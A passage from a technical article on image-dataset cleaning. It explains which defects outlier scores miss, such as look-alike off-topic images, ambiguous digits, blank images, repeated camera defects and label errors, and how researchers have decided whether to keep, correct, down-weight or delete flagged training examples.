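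The 32% is uncertain. It is best read as the share of labels that looked clearly wrong to the crowd, and the share that dermatologists would reject may be much smaller. By majority vote, the dermatologists found only 33 label errors in their 400 examples, or 8%. Since these examples covered the whole range of crowd estimates, the experts can have confirmed label errors in at most about a third of the examples that the crowd's answers put above the threshold. Gröger and colleagues report that experts and crowd agreed on 67% of the examples, but a procedure that never reported a label error would have agreed with the experts on 92%. The dermatologists also agreed only moderately with one another on label errors (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though they agreed almost perfectly on near-duplicates (0.91).

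The off-topic labels are more reliable, with 96% agreement between experts and crowd, and they can be used to test outlier scores directly. The table shows how many off-topic images a reviewer would find with four of the rankings. Isolation forest splits the images at random on their features and treats those isolated after few splits as outliers. The autoencoder ranks images by how badly it reconstructs them, whereas the one in the 2023 paper only supplies features.

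| Ranking | Found in first 100 | In first 500 | In first 1,000 | Share of all 613 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 4 | 18 | 37 | 6% | 0.500 |
| kNN | 25 | 75 | 99 | 16% | 0.636 |
| Autoencoder | 41 | 98 | 150 | 25% | 0.727 |
| Isolation forest | 39 | 113 | 181 | 30% | 0.773 |
| SelfClean | 52 | 105 | 131 | 21% | 0.669 |

Every ranking puts far more off-topic images near the top than a random order would. SelfClean finds the most in its first 100, although its margin of error overlaps with those of the autoencoder and the isolation forest. The order of the methods changes with the number of images reviewed. Between places 501 and 1,000, SelfClean adds only 26 off-topic images, a rate of 5%, which is barely above the dataset's average. The isolation forest adds 68. A team that reviews in batches would switch from SelfClean to the isolation forest after about 500 images.

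kNN often does well on OOD benchmarks but ranks low here, which is a reason not to choose a score based on those benchmarks. However, its features came from a small network trained on ImageNet, and better features might help. The researchers deserve credit for publishing a benchmark on which their own method has a lower AUC than several older ones.

All of SelfClean's first 1,000 near-duplicate pairs were real, but every method did poorly on label errors. None found more than 35 in its first 100 images, when a random 100 would contain about 32. SelfClean had the highest AUC, at 0.58. The poor results may be partly due to the benchmark's labels, since a detector can't score well against labels that experts often reject.

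### A review that uses outlier scores alone

An outlier score alone would be of limited help to a reviewer of Fitzpatrick17k. The three types add up to 9,515 recorded problems, of which 6% are off-topic images. Even if a perfect outlier detector ranked all 613 off-topic images at the top, the reviewer would find the other 94% of problems only by chance. If the dermatologists' figure of 8% for label errors is right, the share of off-topic images rises to about 11%, which is still small.

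A reviewer who reads the first 1,000 images in the isolation forest's ranking would find about 181 off-topic ones. If the reviewer also checks labels, as in the sorting procedure, they might notice around 320 images whose labels the crowd would call wrong. But 1,000 random images would contain about as many, so the ranking doesn't help find them. To find near-duplicates, the reviewer needs a list of pairs, because each copy looks ordinary next to the other.

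Fitzpatrick17k is an unusually messy dataset assembled from web pages, and a carefully checked dataset may have few problems of any kind. The mix of problems will also differ between datasets. In a set of factory images from one camera, most problems may be blur and bad framing, which an outlier score is better at finding. Before computing any score, a team can learn which problems are common in its dataset by sorting 200 random images with the five questions and searching for near-duplicates separately. If the sample contains ten wrong labels and one off-topic image, the review should start with the labels.

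## Problems that outlier scores miss

An outlier score is high only if an image's features lie far from the reference data. Some defects don't change the features, and others move them closer to the middle of the data. Images with these defects rank low, so a reviewer who starts from the top may never reach them. Other checks can find them, and the right one depends on why the score was low.

### Off-topic images that resemble a class

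The ImageNet-1k validation set contains a photograph of a Denison barb, a small aquarium fish, labeled "electric ray". None of the 1,000 classes is correct for it, so the image is off-topic. It may still get a low outlier score, because a classifier learns only the differences that help it separate its own classes. It doesn't need to distinguish a barb from the fish in those classes, so the barb's features can be similar to theirs.

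Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1k from images like this one. They started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier reannotation of ImageNet had not assigned to any class. Their annotators had five kinds of evidence on each image: a description by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the classes that a vision-language model ranked closest, and the classes that people often confuse with the original label. The review had three stages:

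1. Two annotators independently judged every image as outside all classes, valid or ambiguous. To call an image "outside", an annotator had to name what it showed.
2. If the two agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them and all three looked at the image together. Unless all three then agreed, they marked it as ambiguous.

| Earlier verdict | Images | Outside all classes | Valid | Ambiguous |
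|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no ImageNet-1k class" | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| "uncertain" | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The first row covers 474 images that earlier annotators said fitted no class. The new review found a valid object in 42% of them, which shows the risk of deleting images on one reviewer's judgment. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so a reviewer should compare an image with the closest classes before rejecting it.

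The 655 images that passed the review show 522 different things. More than half (358) show a close relative of the labeled class, such as another breed or a nearly identical musical instrument. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested how many of the 655 a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the valid images. They combined eight classifiers with 21 outlier detectors and also tried eight vision-language models. These models place images and words in the same feature space, so they can measure how well a name fits a picture. The table shows the best result of each approach.

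| Approach | Best combination | Off-topic images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and outlier detector | DINOv3 with relative Mahalanobis++ | 64.4% |
| Vision-language model, names of the valid classes only | SigLIP 2 | 71.8% |
| The same, plus names of many other things | SigLIP 2 | 51.2% |
| The same, plus the correct names of the off-topic objects | SigLIP 2 | 6.0% |

The last row needs the answers in advance, so it isn't a usable detector. Without them, every combination accepted at least 51%. A kNN score on DINOv3 features, which a team without reliable labels might well choose, accepted 84%.

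Even the best usable result leaves a reviewer with many images to check. The threshold flags 320 off-topic images, but it also flags about 2,420 valid ones, which is 5% of the 48,365 valid images. Only 12% of the flagged images are off-topic, and the threshold misses another 335 off-topic images, which stay in the dataset.

The third and fourth rows use a score that compares two totals:

score(x) = V / (V + O)

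V is the image's total similarity to the names of the valid classes, and O is its total similarity to the other names. A low score marks an image as off-topic. Suppose the barb has a total similarity of 5 to the valid names and 1 to the other names. Its score is 5/6, or 0.83, and it passes as valid. If someone adds "Denison barb" to the other names, with a similarity of 15, the score drops to 5/21, or 0.24. The 6.0% in the last row shows that the model's features can separate most of these images from valid ones once the list contains the right names. The researchers got their best usable lists by asking GPT-5.4 for 20 near relatives of each class. A team can do the same for its own dataset, and domain experts can add to the list. For traffic signs, the list might include foreign signs, advertising boards and stickers on lorries.

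Fi-ImageNet-1k is hard because every image in it once passed a human check as a member of some class. The annotators also left out pictures without an identifiable object, so the bare wall from the pedestrian dataset would not be in it. With the classifier EVA-02, the best detector accepted 65.0% of these images but only 16.9% of those in NINCO, an older collection of off-topic images that people had also checked. The 51% miss rate therefore applies to look-alikes, not to off-topic images in general. Still, Krumpl and colleagues concluded from their industrial images that detecting even clearly unrelated objects remains an unsolved problem.

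The detectors in these tests ignored the image labels. A classifier that has never seen the barb may predict some kind of fish, but it isn't especially likely to predict "electric ray". Comparing its prediction with the label might therefore catch some look-alikes that an outlier score misses, although Rozumnyi and colleagues didn't test this.

### Ambiguous images in crowded regions

A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is hard to read, but it isn't necessarily rare. If the training set contains several hundred of them, each one's nearest neighbours are other such digits, so its outlier score is low.

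Researchers distinguish two reasons why a model can be uncertain about an image. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data, so it is high for an unfamiliar image and falls when the developer adds that image to the training set and retrains. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from an unclear input and remains however many similar images the developer adds. At best, an outlier score detects only epistemic uncertainty.

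Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, created Ambiguous-MNIST to study the difference. They encoded pairs of digits with a variational autoencoder, mixed the two codes and decoded the result into an image with features of both digits. They then trained networks on equal numbers of ordinary and ambiguous digits. The density of the training data around an image's features, which is a kind of outlier score, separated digits from pictures of clothing. It did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, because their densities overlapped. The entropy of the classifier's output probabilities did:

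H = −Σ p · log p

Entropy is high when a network splits its output between classes. An output of 0.5 for "4" and 0.5 for "9" has an entropy of 0.69, while an output of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06. On unfamiliar images, entropy can take any value, so Mukhoti and colleagues check the density of the image's features first. If the density is low, the image is unfamiliar and the entropy means little. If the density is high, high entropy marks the image as ambiguous and low entropy marks it as clear. The method works poorly with networks that give unfamiliar images nearly the same features as familiar ones. In their tests, the density from two older network designs couldn't even separate digits from clothing.

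Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty can waste labelling effort. In one experiment, a program chose images for labelling from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. When it chose by entropy, it kept selecting ambiguous digits, and the resulting classifier's accuracy never rose above about 50%. When it chose by density, accuracy reached 70% with 240 labelled images.

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, criticise Ambiguous-MNIST as circular because its makers selected the images using the same kind of uncertainty measures that researchers then test on them. Also, 37% of the supposedly ambiguous images have labels that name only one class. They built a replacement by searching another autoencoder's latent space for points between two classes. A classifier's first choice was right for 53% of the new images, and one of its first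 two choices was right for 98%, close to what one would expect if the images really belonged to two classes. They then compared 16 scores on several kinds of problem image. The table gives AUCs for five of these scores on MNIST networks.

| Score | Ambiguous digits | Corrupted digits | Pictures of clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the classifier's output | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Surprise adequacy, distance-based (DSA) | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
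| Surprise adequacy, likelihood-based | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Surprise adequacy, Mahalanobis-based | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The scores that are best at finding clothing are poor at finding ambiguous digits. An AUC of 0.17 means that an ambiguous digit got a lower outlier score than an ordinary one 83% of the time. The generated images may partly explain this, since they could resemble one another more than handwritten digits do.

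DSA scored 0.48 in the 2022 experiment, but in the 2021 study it found a network's errors on ordinary MNIST with an AUC of 0.976. The training data probably explain the difference. The 2022 training set included many ambiguous digits, so a new ambiguous digit had close neighbours. Such digits are scarce in ordinary MNIST, and each one lies in a gap between classes. If this explanation is right, an outlier score finds ambiguous images only when the training set contains few of them.

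Entropy also has a base-rate problem on real data. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST test images with the highest entropy and judged only 18 to be ambiguous. The others were clear digits that the network classified with low confidence, or shapes that hardly looked like digits.

### What disagreement adds

Several models can help to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Suppose two networks classify two images. On the first image, each network gives "4" and "9" a probability of 0.5. On the second, one network is certain of "4" and the other is certain of "9". The average output is 0.5 and 0.5 both times, so the entropy of the average is 0.69 for both images. It splits into two parts:

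entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement

For the first image, the average entropy is 0.69 and the disagreement is 0, so the networks all make the same uncertain prediction, which points to an unclear image. For the second, the average entropy is 0 and the disagreement is 0.69, which points to missing training data. A team that looks only at the averaged output can't tell these images apart. In practice, the team would train perhaps five networks from different random starting weights and send images with high average entropy and low disagreement to human readers.

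Human disagreement is more direct evidence, but it is expensive to collect. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how many people chose each class for each image. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) points out that a majority vote can return the correct label while hiding how unsure people were. For one picture of a deer, the annotators did not agree at all and could not recover the label.

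Peterson and colleagues also trained networks on the full distribution of people's answers for each image. These networks were about one percentage point more accurate than networks trained on single labels when tested on other CIFAR-10 images, and two points more accurate on less similar photographs. The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects.

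Most reviews have two readers per image, and two readers often miss ambiguity. If 30% of people would call a digit a 9 and the rest a 4, the chance that two readers disagree is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. With five readers, the chance of at least one disagreement is 83%. A sensible compromise is to add three more readers when the first two disagree or when the classifier's entropy is high. Disagreement can also mean that one reader was careless or that the labelling instructions are unclear, so it helps to ask the readers for their reasons.

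### Simple images that look too normal

Some outlier scores rank images from other datasets as more normal than the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that assigns every image a probability density, on the photographs in CIFAR-10. They then measured how many bits per pixel value the model needs to encode an image. Fewer bits mean a higher density.

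| Images | Bits per pixel value |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| A single colour | 0.589 |

A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned much higher likelihoods to images of house numbers, which it was not trained on, than to its own training photographs. The difference between the test photographs and the house numbers was about 3,300 bits per image, summed over 3,072 pixel values. Two other kinds of generative model made the same error, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs.

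Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the data, which a one-dimensional example can illustrate. Suppose a model has learned a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a constant, the average log density it gives to a set of points is minus half their average squared value. This average is −0.5 for the training data, but rises to −0.125 for foreign data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25. The foreign points all lie near the peak of the curve, although a sample from the curve would hardly ever cluster so tightly. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as the photographs and a smaller variance, so they sit inside the photographs' distribution in the same way.

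As a check, the researchers made images greyer, which reduces their variance, and the likelihood rose. Their derivation uses an approximation and covers only a simplified version of Glow, so it is a plausible but unproven explanation for the other models.

*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) later reported that SVHN's official training and test sets don't follow the same distribution. That matters for models trained on SVHN, but it can't explain why a model trained on other photographs assigns higher likelihood to house numbers.

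Later methods try to correct the likelihood. Input complexity subtracts the size of the compressed image file from the number of bits the model uses to encode the image. In an invented example, a photograph that takes 3.5 bits per value and compresses to 4.5 scores −1.0. A house number that takes 2.4 and compresses to 2.6 scores −0.2, so it now counts as the more unusual image. Likelihood regret refits the encoder of a variational autoencoder to the single image being scored and measures how much the likelihood improves. The improvement should be larger for unfamiliar images.

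Reconstruction error has a similar weakness, because simple images are easy to rebuild. In the 2022 comparison by Weiss and colleagues, an autoencoder trained on digits recognised clothing as foreign almost perfectly, but one trained on clothing and tested on digits had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance. The distance-based and Mahalanobis-based versions of surprise adequacy, which use features from the classifier, were much less affected, reaching 0.90 and 0.95 on the same test. Classifier features can still fail, though, and black images passed as normal in Müller and Hein's tests.

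A reviewer can notice this failure by checking the lowest-scoring images as well as the highest. If the most "normal" images in a dataset of street scenes are lens caps and patches of fog, the score is measuring simplicity. It is even quicker to measure brightness, contrast and sharpness directly, which takes one line of code each. Sorting a folder by file size also often groups blank frames together, because they compress to almost nothing.

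### Repeated defects

An outlier score measures how rare something is, so it can't find a defect that is common. Suppose a team collects 10,000 images with five cameras, and one camera has a scratched lens, so about 2,000 images show the same scratch. Each of these images has hundreds of close neighbours with the scratch, so its distance-based score is low. An autoencoder trained on the dataset can also learn to reproduce the scratch from the 2,000 examples. Adding an image to the training data raises the density around it, which is why the density check by Mukhoti and colleagues works on new images but fails on these.

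Masking is a milder form of this problem. Removing the images with the highest outlier scores and scoring the dataset again can reveal a small masked group, but it won't reveal the scratched images, because they are among the most typical in the dataset.

Random sampling usually finds common defects. If 1% of 10,000 images have a defect, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of containing at least one of them, and if 2,000 images are scratched, the sample would contain about 40. Defects that are neither isolated nor common are harder to find. A group of 20 faulty images is large enough for a kNN score with k = 10 to miss, but a random sample of 200 has only a 33% chance of containing one. Grouping the images by their features and looking at a few from every group, however small, is a better way to find these.

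Records of where the images came from are just as useful. A team can sort the dataset by camera, date, site and annotator, and compare brightness, sharpness and class proportions between the groups. It can also average each camera's images pixel by pixel. The changing scenes blur into grey, while a scratch that is always in the same place stays visible.

The team should also check whether the defect is more common in one class than in others. If the scratched camera took most of the pictures of lorries, a classifier may learn that a scratch means "lorry". The team won't see this mistake in the test accuracy if the test images come from the same camera, so it needs test images of lorries from a different one.

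Some repeated defects are predictable enough to filter out before anyone computes a score. Krumpl and colleagues checked their industrial images semi-automatically for objects that were too small, too dark or touching one another. They also cleaned and inspected the sorting machine after every run and photographed only one class at a time, so that objects left over from one run would not appear in the next run's images.

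### Label errors on typical images

The outlier score in Ouyang and colleagues' 2023 paper does not use the labels, so a clear 7 labelled "1" looks as normal as any other 7. If the errors are spread at random over the images, the AUC for finding them is 0.5, whichever features are used. Real label errors tend to be more common on difficult images, so the AUC may be somewhat higher in practice, but the score will still miss errors on easy images.

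Label errors can be a large part of the problem. Rozumnyi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of the labels in the ImageNet validation set, roughly 3,000 of 50,000, are wrong. In CleanPatrick, recorded label errors far outnumbered off-topic images.

Any check for label errors has to compare the label with something else. The usual choice is a classifier trained with held-out folds, since a network can memorise a wrong label and then confirm it. The developer sorts the images by the probability that the classifier gives to the recorded label. Three digits with the label "1" show how to read the result:

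| Image | Probability of "1" | Probability of "7" | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 7 | 0.01 | 0.98 | label error |
| A 1 with a long upper stroke | 0.48 | 0.50 | ambiguous |
| A clear 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | nothing wrong |

These numbers are invented. A reviewer still has to look at the first two images, because a classifier can be confidently wrong about a rare valid example. The method also fails if the labelling errors follow a rule. If one supplier labels every 1 with a long upper stroke as a 7, and most such digits come from that supplier, the classifier learns the rule and predicts the same wrong labels. The team then has to compare a sample of the supplier's labels with labels that other people assigned independently.

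### Which check finds which defect

The table starts with the one kind of defect for which the outlier score is the right tool. The last column gives the main reason each check can fail.

| Defect | Why the outlier score may be low | Check that finds it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic image unlike any class | usually high | reading the ranking from the top | unsuitable features |
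| Off-topic image that resembles a class | features lie inside the class | naming the object without seeing the label; comparison with a list of near relatives | the list lacks the right name |
| Ambiguous image | similar images are common | entropy of the classifier's output, then several readers | most high-entropy images may be clear |
| Blank, dark or very smooth image | simple images are easy to rebuild and can lie near the middle of the data | brightness, contrast, sharpness and file size; reading the ranking from the bottom | valid images can be simple too |
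| Small group with the same defect | the images are one another's neighbours | grouping by features and viewing every group | the features ignore the defect |
| Defect common to one camera or site | the defect is typical of the dataset | random sample; comparison and average image by source | no record of the source |
| Near-duplicate | each copy looks ordinary | list of the closest image pairs | different objects can look alike |
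| Wrong label on a typical image | the score ignores labels | prediction by a classifier trained on other images | the classifier is wrong |
| Wrong labels throughout one source | the score ignores labels | independent labels for a sample from each source | the new annotators make the same mistake |

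## Deciding what to do with flagged training data

A review gives the team a finding for each flagged training image, such as "label error" or "rare valid example". Whether to keep, correct or remove the image depends on how each choice would affect the model's performance. Reviewers can't tell this by looking at the image, and in experiments, cleaning has sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it.

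### Six options

Training usually minimises an average loss, to which each image contributes with a weight w:

total loss = Σ w_i · loss_i / Σ w_i

Keeping an image means giving it a weight of 1, deleting it means a weight of 0, and down-weighting means anything in between. Down-weighting suits images that reviewers couldn't agree on. With a weight of 0.25, four such images count as much as one ordinary image.

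The other three options change the data. The team can correct the label, replace the picture with a better one (by recropping the original photograph or photographing the object again), or collect more images of the same kind. Ten new pictures of half-hidden signs let the network learn how such signs vary, whereas giving one picture a weight of 10 only repeats that picture.

### Three questions for each image

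What to do with a flagged example depends partly on whether its input is in the intended domain, whether a person can determine the label from the input that the model will get, and whether the deployed system will receive such inputs.

| In the domain? | Label recoverable? | Will the system meet such inputs? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | keep, correct the label if it is wrong, and collect more if there are few |
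| yes | yes | no | re-crop or recapture; if that is impossible, keep or down-weight |
| yes | no | yes | take out of ordinary training; use it to teach the system to return "unreadable" |
| yes | no | no | delete |
| no | either | yes | take out of ordinary training; use it to develop a way of rejecting such inputs |
| no | either | no | delete |

The first and third questions can have different answers. A digit reader isn't meant to handle letters, but people will write letters in the boxes anyway. Conversely, a photograph can show something inside the domain but have a defect that arose only while the team was preparing the dataset.

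People can still recognise the cropped horse from CIFAR-10. If the classifier will sort users' holiday photographs, which will include many such pictures, the team should keep this one. If a preprocessing script cut off the body and the deployed camera always shows whole animals, the team should crop the original photograph again. If the original is unavailable, keeping the picture is still reasonable because its label is correct.

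The team may know the right label for an illegible digit from other information, such as a town's name showing that a digit in its postcode must be a 3. But the model gets only the pixels, so training on this label would teach it to read a smear as a 3. The image belongs in the third row if customers will keep writing like this, and in the fourth if the smear came from a scanner that has since been repaired. If people are split between two digits, the team can instead train on the distribution of their answers, as Peterson and colleagues did with CIFAR-10.

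A speed-limit sign behind a branch is in the domain of a sign reader for cars, which will encounter such signs every summer. If the number is still readable, the team should keep the image and look for other signs behind branches, since more frames of the same sign would add little. If leaves cover the number completely, the next video frame may reveal it, but only a system that works on video can use that frame to recover the label.

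### How bad examples disturb training

The two main reasons to clean flagged data are that a badly cropped or blurred image may have lost the information the network should learn from, and that a wrong label trains the network toward the wrong answer.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each class output is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose a network gives a clear image of a 7 a probability of 0.98 for "7" and 0.01 for "1". With the correct label, the gradient for "7" is 0.98 − 1 = −0.02, a slight push upwards. If the image is mislabelled "1", the gradient for "7" is 0.98, a push downwards that is 49 times as strong. A few wrong labels can therefore outweigh many correct ones late in training. However, a rare valid example that the network gets wrong also produces a large gradient, which helps correct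 the error. Deleting every image with a large gradient would remove these useful examples along with the mislabelled ones.

In *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset*, Kertész (2021) combined relabelling with deletion. He changed a validation image's label if the predictions of at least five of ten models contradicted it and included no more than two alternatives. If there were three or more alternatives, he removed the image. He also removed many images whose labelled class was missing from most models' top five predictions, which often happened when the object was tiny or the picture was poor. He reports that earlier projects improved accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points by deleting up to about 10% of the training set, and he reports gains of 2 to 2.4% for two small networks.

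The larger gain is hard to interpret because Kertész cleaned both the training and the validation images. Cleaning the validation images alone raised the accuracy of models that others had trained by 7 to 11 points. A network trained on the cleaned images may score better partly because the validation images contain the same kind of automatic corrections.

### Memorised examples that help

Deleting a rare valid example can make the model worse at similar rare inputs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested a theory of why this happens. According to the theory, real data contain many small groups, such as an unusual kind of bee or an uncommon view of a bobsled, and the training set may have just one image from a group. A network can classify new members of that group only if it has memorised that image. Nothing in the training data distinguishes such an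 image from a mislabelled one, so a training procedure that maximises accuracy has to memorise both.

They measure how much a network memorises training image i by

mem(i) = P(correct on i | trained with i) − P(correct on i | trained without i)

The influence of image i on a test image has the same form, with "correct on the test image" in place of "correct on i". Computing either value directly takes too much compute, because estimating it to within about 0.1 requires on the order of 100 training runs without each image, or 5 million runs for 50,000 images.

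Their estimator uses the same training runs for all images. The researchers trained each network on a random 70% of the training set, then compared, for each image, the networks trained on it with those trained without it. For CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes, they trained 4,000 networks, so each image was in the training data of about 2,800 and missing from about 1,200. If 95% of the networks trained on an image and 20% of those trained without it classify it correctly, its memorisation value is 0.75. For ImageNet they trained 2,000 networks.

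About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than random ones, even though they included outliers and mislabelled images.

The researchers then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the network had memorised the training image (a value of at least 0.25) and training on that image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 points.

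| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in the pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depend on a single training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

On CIFAR-100, they deleted the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, and retrained. Over 100 runs, average accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 points of the 2.54-point overall drop. A small drop in overall accuracy can therefore include a severe loss on a small group of inputs.

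These numbers don't predict how much harm deleting images with high outlier scores would do, because Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their influence on the same test images. Some of the benefit comes from a flaw in the data, since pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were separate pictures that looked very similar. On MNIST the effect was small, so deleting a few odd digits there probably does little harm.

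Feldman and Zhang took the features from a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only its last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images had a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The features of memorised images had already moved close to those of other images in their class. An outlier score that uses these features may therefore miss odd images that the network has memorised, which is another reason to hold out each training image and score it with a network trained on the other folds.

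### Small groups and hard images

Later work mostly supports the concern about rare examples. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) used a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few training images to test a training method that suppresses memorisation. With this method, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. Larger classes improved only sometimes. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) uses oddly written 3s from MNIST to illustrate images that a network can recognise only through memorisation. Ouyang and colleagues' score ranks this kind of digit near the top.

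Automatic cleaning also tends to affect small groups more. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) examines how detectors of wrong labels confuse minority-class examples with errors. Calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, helped separate the two. *RCAP* (2026) criticises methods that save computing time by skipping some training data, because they can do well on average but poorly on harder or minority groups. But the effect may be small. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) filters out outlying examples to protect privacy, and describes the harm to minority groups as mild when the groups are large enough or the filter removes few points.

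Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, measured how many clean images an automatic cleaner removes. They corrupted 5% of CIFAR-10, mostly by changing labels. One version of their cleaner caught 98% of the 2,500 corrupted images but also removed about 4,900 clean ones. In their main analysis of such mistakes, 53% of the wrongly removed images were among the hardest fifth of their class. This share was 74% with 10% corruption but only 0.1% with 40%. It probably fell because corrupted images filled nearly the whole hardest fifth, leaving hardly any clean images there, so the drop doesn't mean that hard images are safe in very dirty datasets.

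Keeping a few rare images isn't always enough. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) studies data in which a misleading feature predicts the class for most examples. If a scratched camera took most of the pictures of lorries, as in the earlier example, the network can rely on the scratch and memorise the few pictures without it, without learning what a lorry looks like. It then fails on new pictures of lorries that lack the scratch. Collecting more pictures without the scratch makes memorisation less effective as a substitute for learning what a lorry looks like.

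Some evidence also supports deliberately adding difficult images. Heidecker, El-Khateeb and colleagues (2024), in *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation*, split a set of street scenes into four parts and trained a network on the first. They then added the images from the next part in which the network's uncertainty suggested at least one corner case, retrained, and repeated the process. The final network did better than one trained on all the images, despite using about 10% fewer. This evidence is weak because nearly every image contained a suspected corner case and the study did not test a random selection of the same size.

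In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting with far more training examples (P) than dimensions (N), the best strategy is to keep only the 2N hardest examples. The test error then shrinks in proportion to N/P instead of √(N/P). With N = 100 and P = 1,000,000, these values are 0.0001 and 0.01. In a real dataset, many of the wrong labels are among the hardest examples, so a team would have to correct those labels before trying anything similar.

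### Cleaning crop labels for WorldCereal

The most detailed recent test of deleting and down-weighting flagged data concerns WorldCereal, a system funded by the European Space Agency that maps farmland by recognising crops from satellite data. Each training example is a point on the map with a crop label, a year of monthly satellite measurements, and weather and terrain data. The labels come from farm registers, field surveys and older maps, and some are wrong.

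In *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets*, Shah, Van Tricht and colleagues (2026) compare each point only with points that have the same label in the same area. Wheat in Europe looks nothing like wheat in a dry region, so a worldwide comparison would flag ordinary fields. The method has four steps:

1. A pretrained network turns the data for each point into 128 features.
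2. The program computes the centre of each local group. It discards the most distant points, recomputes the centre from the rest, and repeats this until the centre is stable. With the points 1, 2, 3 and 10, the first centre is 4, and without the 10 it is 2. This reduces masking.
3. It combines each point's distance from the centre with the average distance to its nearest neighbours in the group.
4. It flags points whose score is more than four median absolute deviations above the group's median, but never more than 10% of a group.

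Flagged points in roughly the top 2% of their group count as "suspects" and those in the top 1% as "candidates" for removal. The program can also give flagged points a lower weight. With the stricter of two settings and a minimum weight of zero, a flagged point with a score of 0.99 gets a weight of about 0.4, while all unflagged points keep a weight of 1.

The researchers planted wrong labels to check whether flagging would catch them. "Gross" errors replaced the label with any other class, and "subtle" errors replaced it with a class that grows in the same area. The table shows how many times more common these errors were among flagged points than in the data as a whole. The last two columns concern the networks trained later. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so rare crops count as much as common ones. F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 100.

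| Region | Gross errors | Subtle errors | Macro-F1 without cleaning | Change with the best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Africa | 2.5× | 2.6× | 34.2 | +2.0 |
| Middle Africa | 4.5× | 3.3× | 78.6 | +3.4 |
| South-Eastern Asia | 5.0× | 3.0× | 90.5 | +2.2 |
| South America | 4.9× | 3.6× | 58.4 | +1.2 |
| Southern Asia | 4.3× | 3.8× | 71.4 | +1.5 |

If 2% of all labels are planted errors and flagged labels contain them at five times that rate, only 10% of the flagged labels are planted errors. The other 90% may be errors that were already in the data or unusual but correct fields.

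When the researchers changed all the labels from one source, detection was no better than chance (1.0×, AUC 0.50), because the wrong labels formed consistent groups of their own. The local outlier factor and isolation forest also did no better than chance, even on scattered errors. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers ran both methods on all classes together, so the scores ignored the labels.

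A second test used real held-out data and left the trained models unchanged. The researchers scored each model's predictions twice, once with all held-out points weighted equally and once with flagged points down-weighted. For crop types, down-weighting raised macro-F1 in 54 of 55 models, by 0.59 points on average with the stricter setting, and for land cover it raised macro-F1 in all 55. Models therefore disagree with the labels of flagged points unusually often. Those labels may be wrong, or they may be correct but the points hard to classify. The 55 results for each task aren't independent, because the models come from only five regions and the eleven models in each region share the same held-out points.

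An annotator also inspected flagged points on satellite images. None of those with crop labels looked clearly correct, but many were impossible to judge. Among the flagged shrubland points, 31% looked correctly labelled. There was no control sample of unflagged points.

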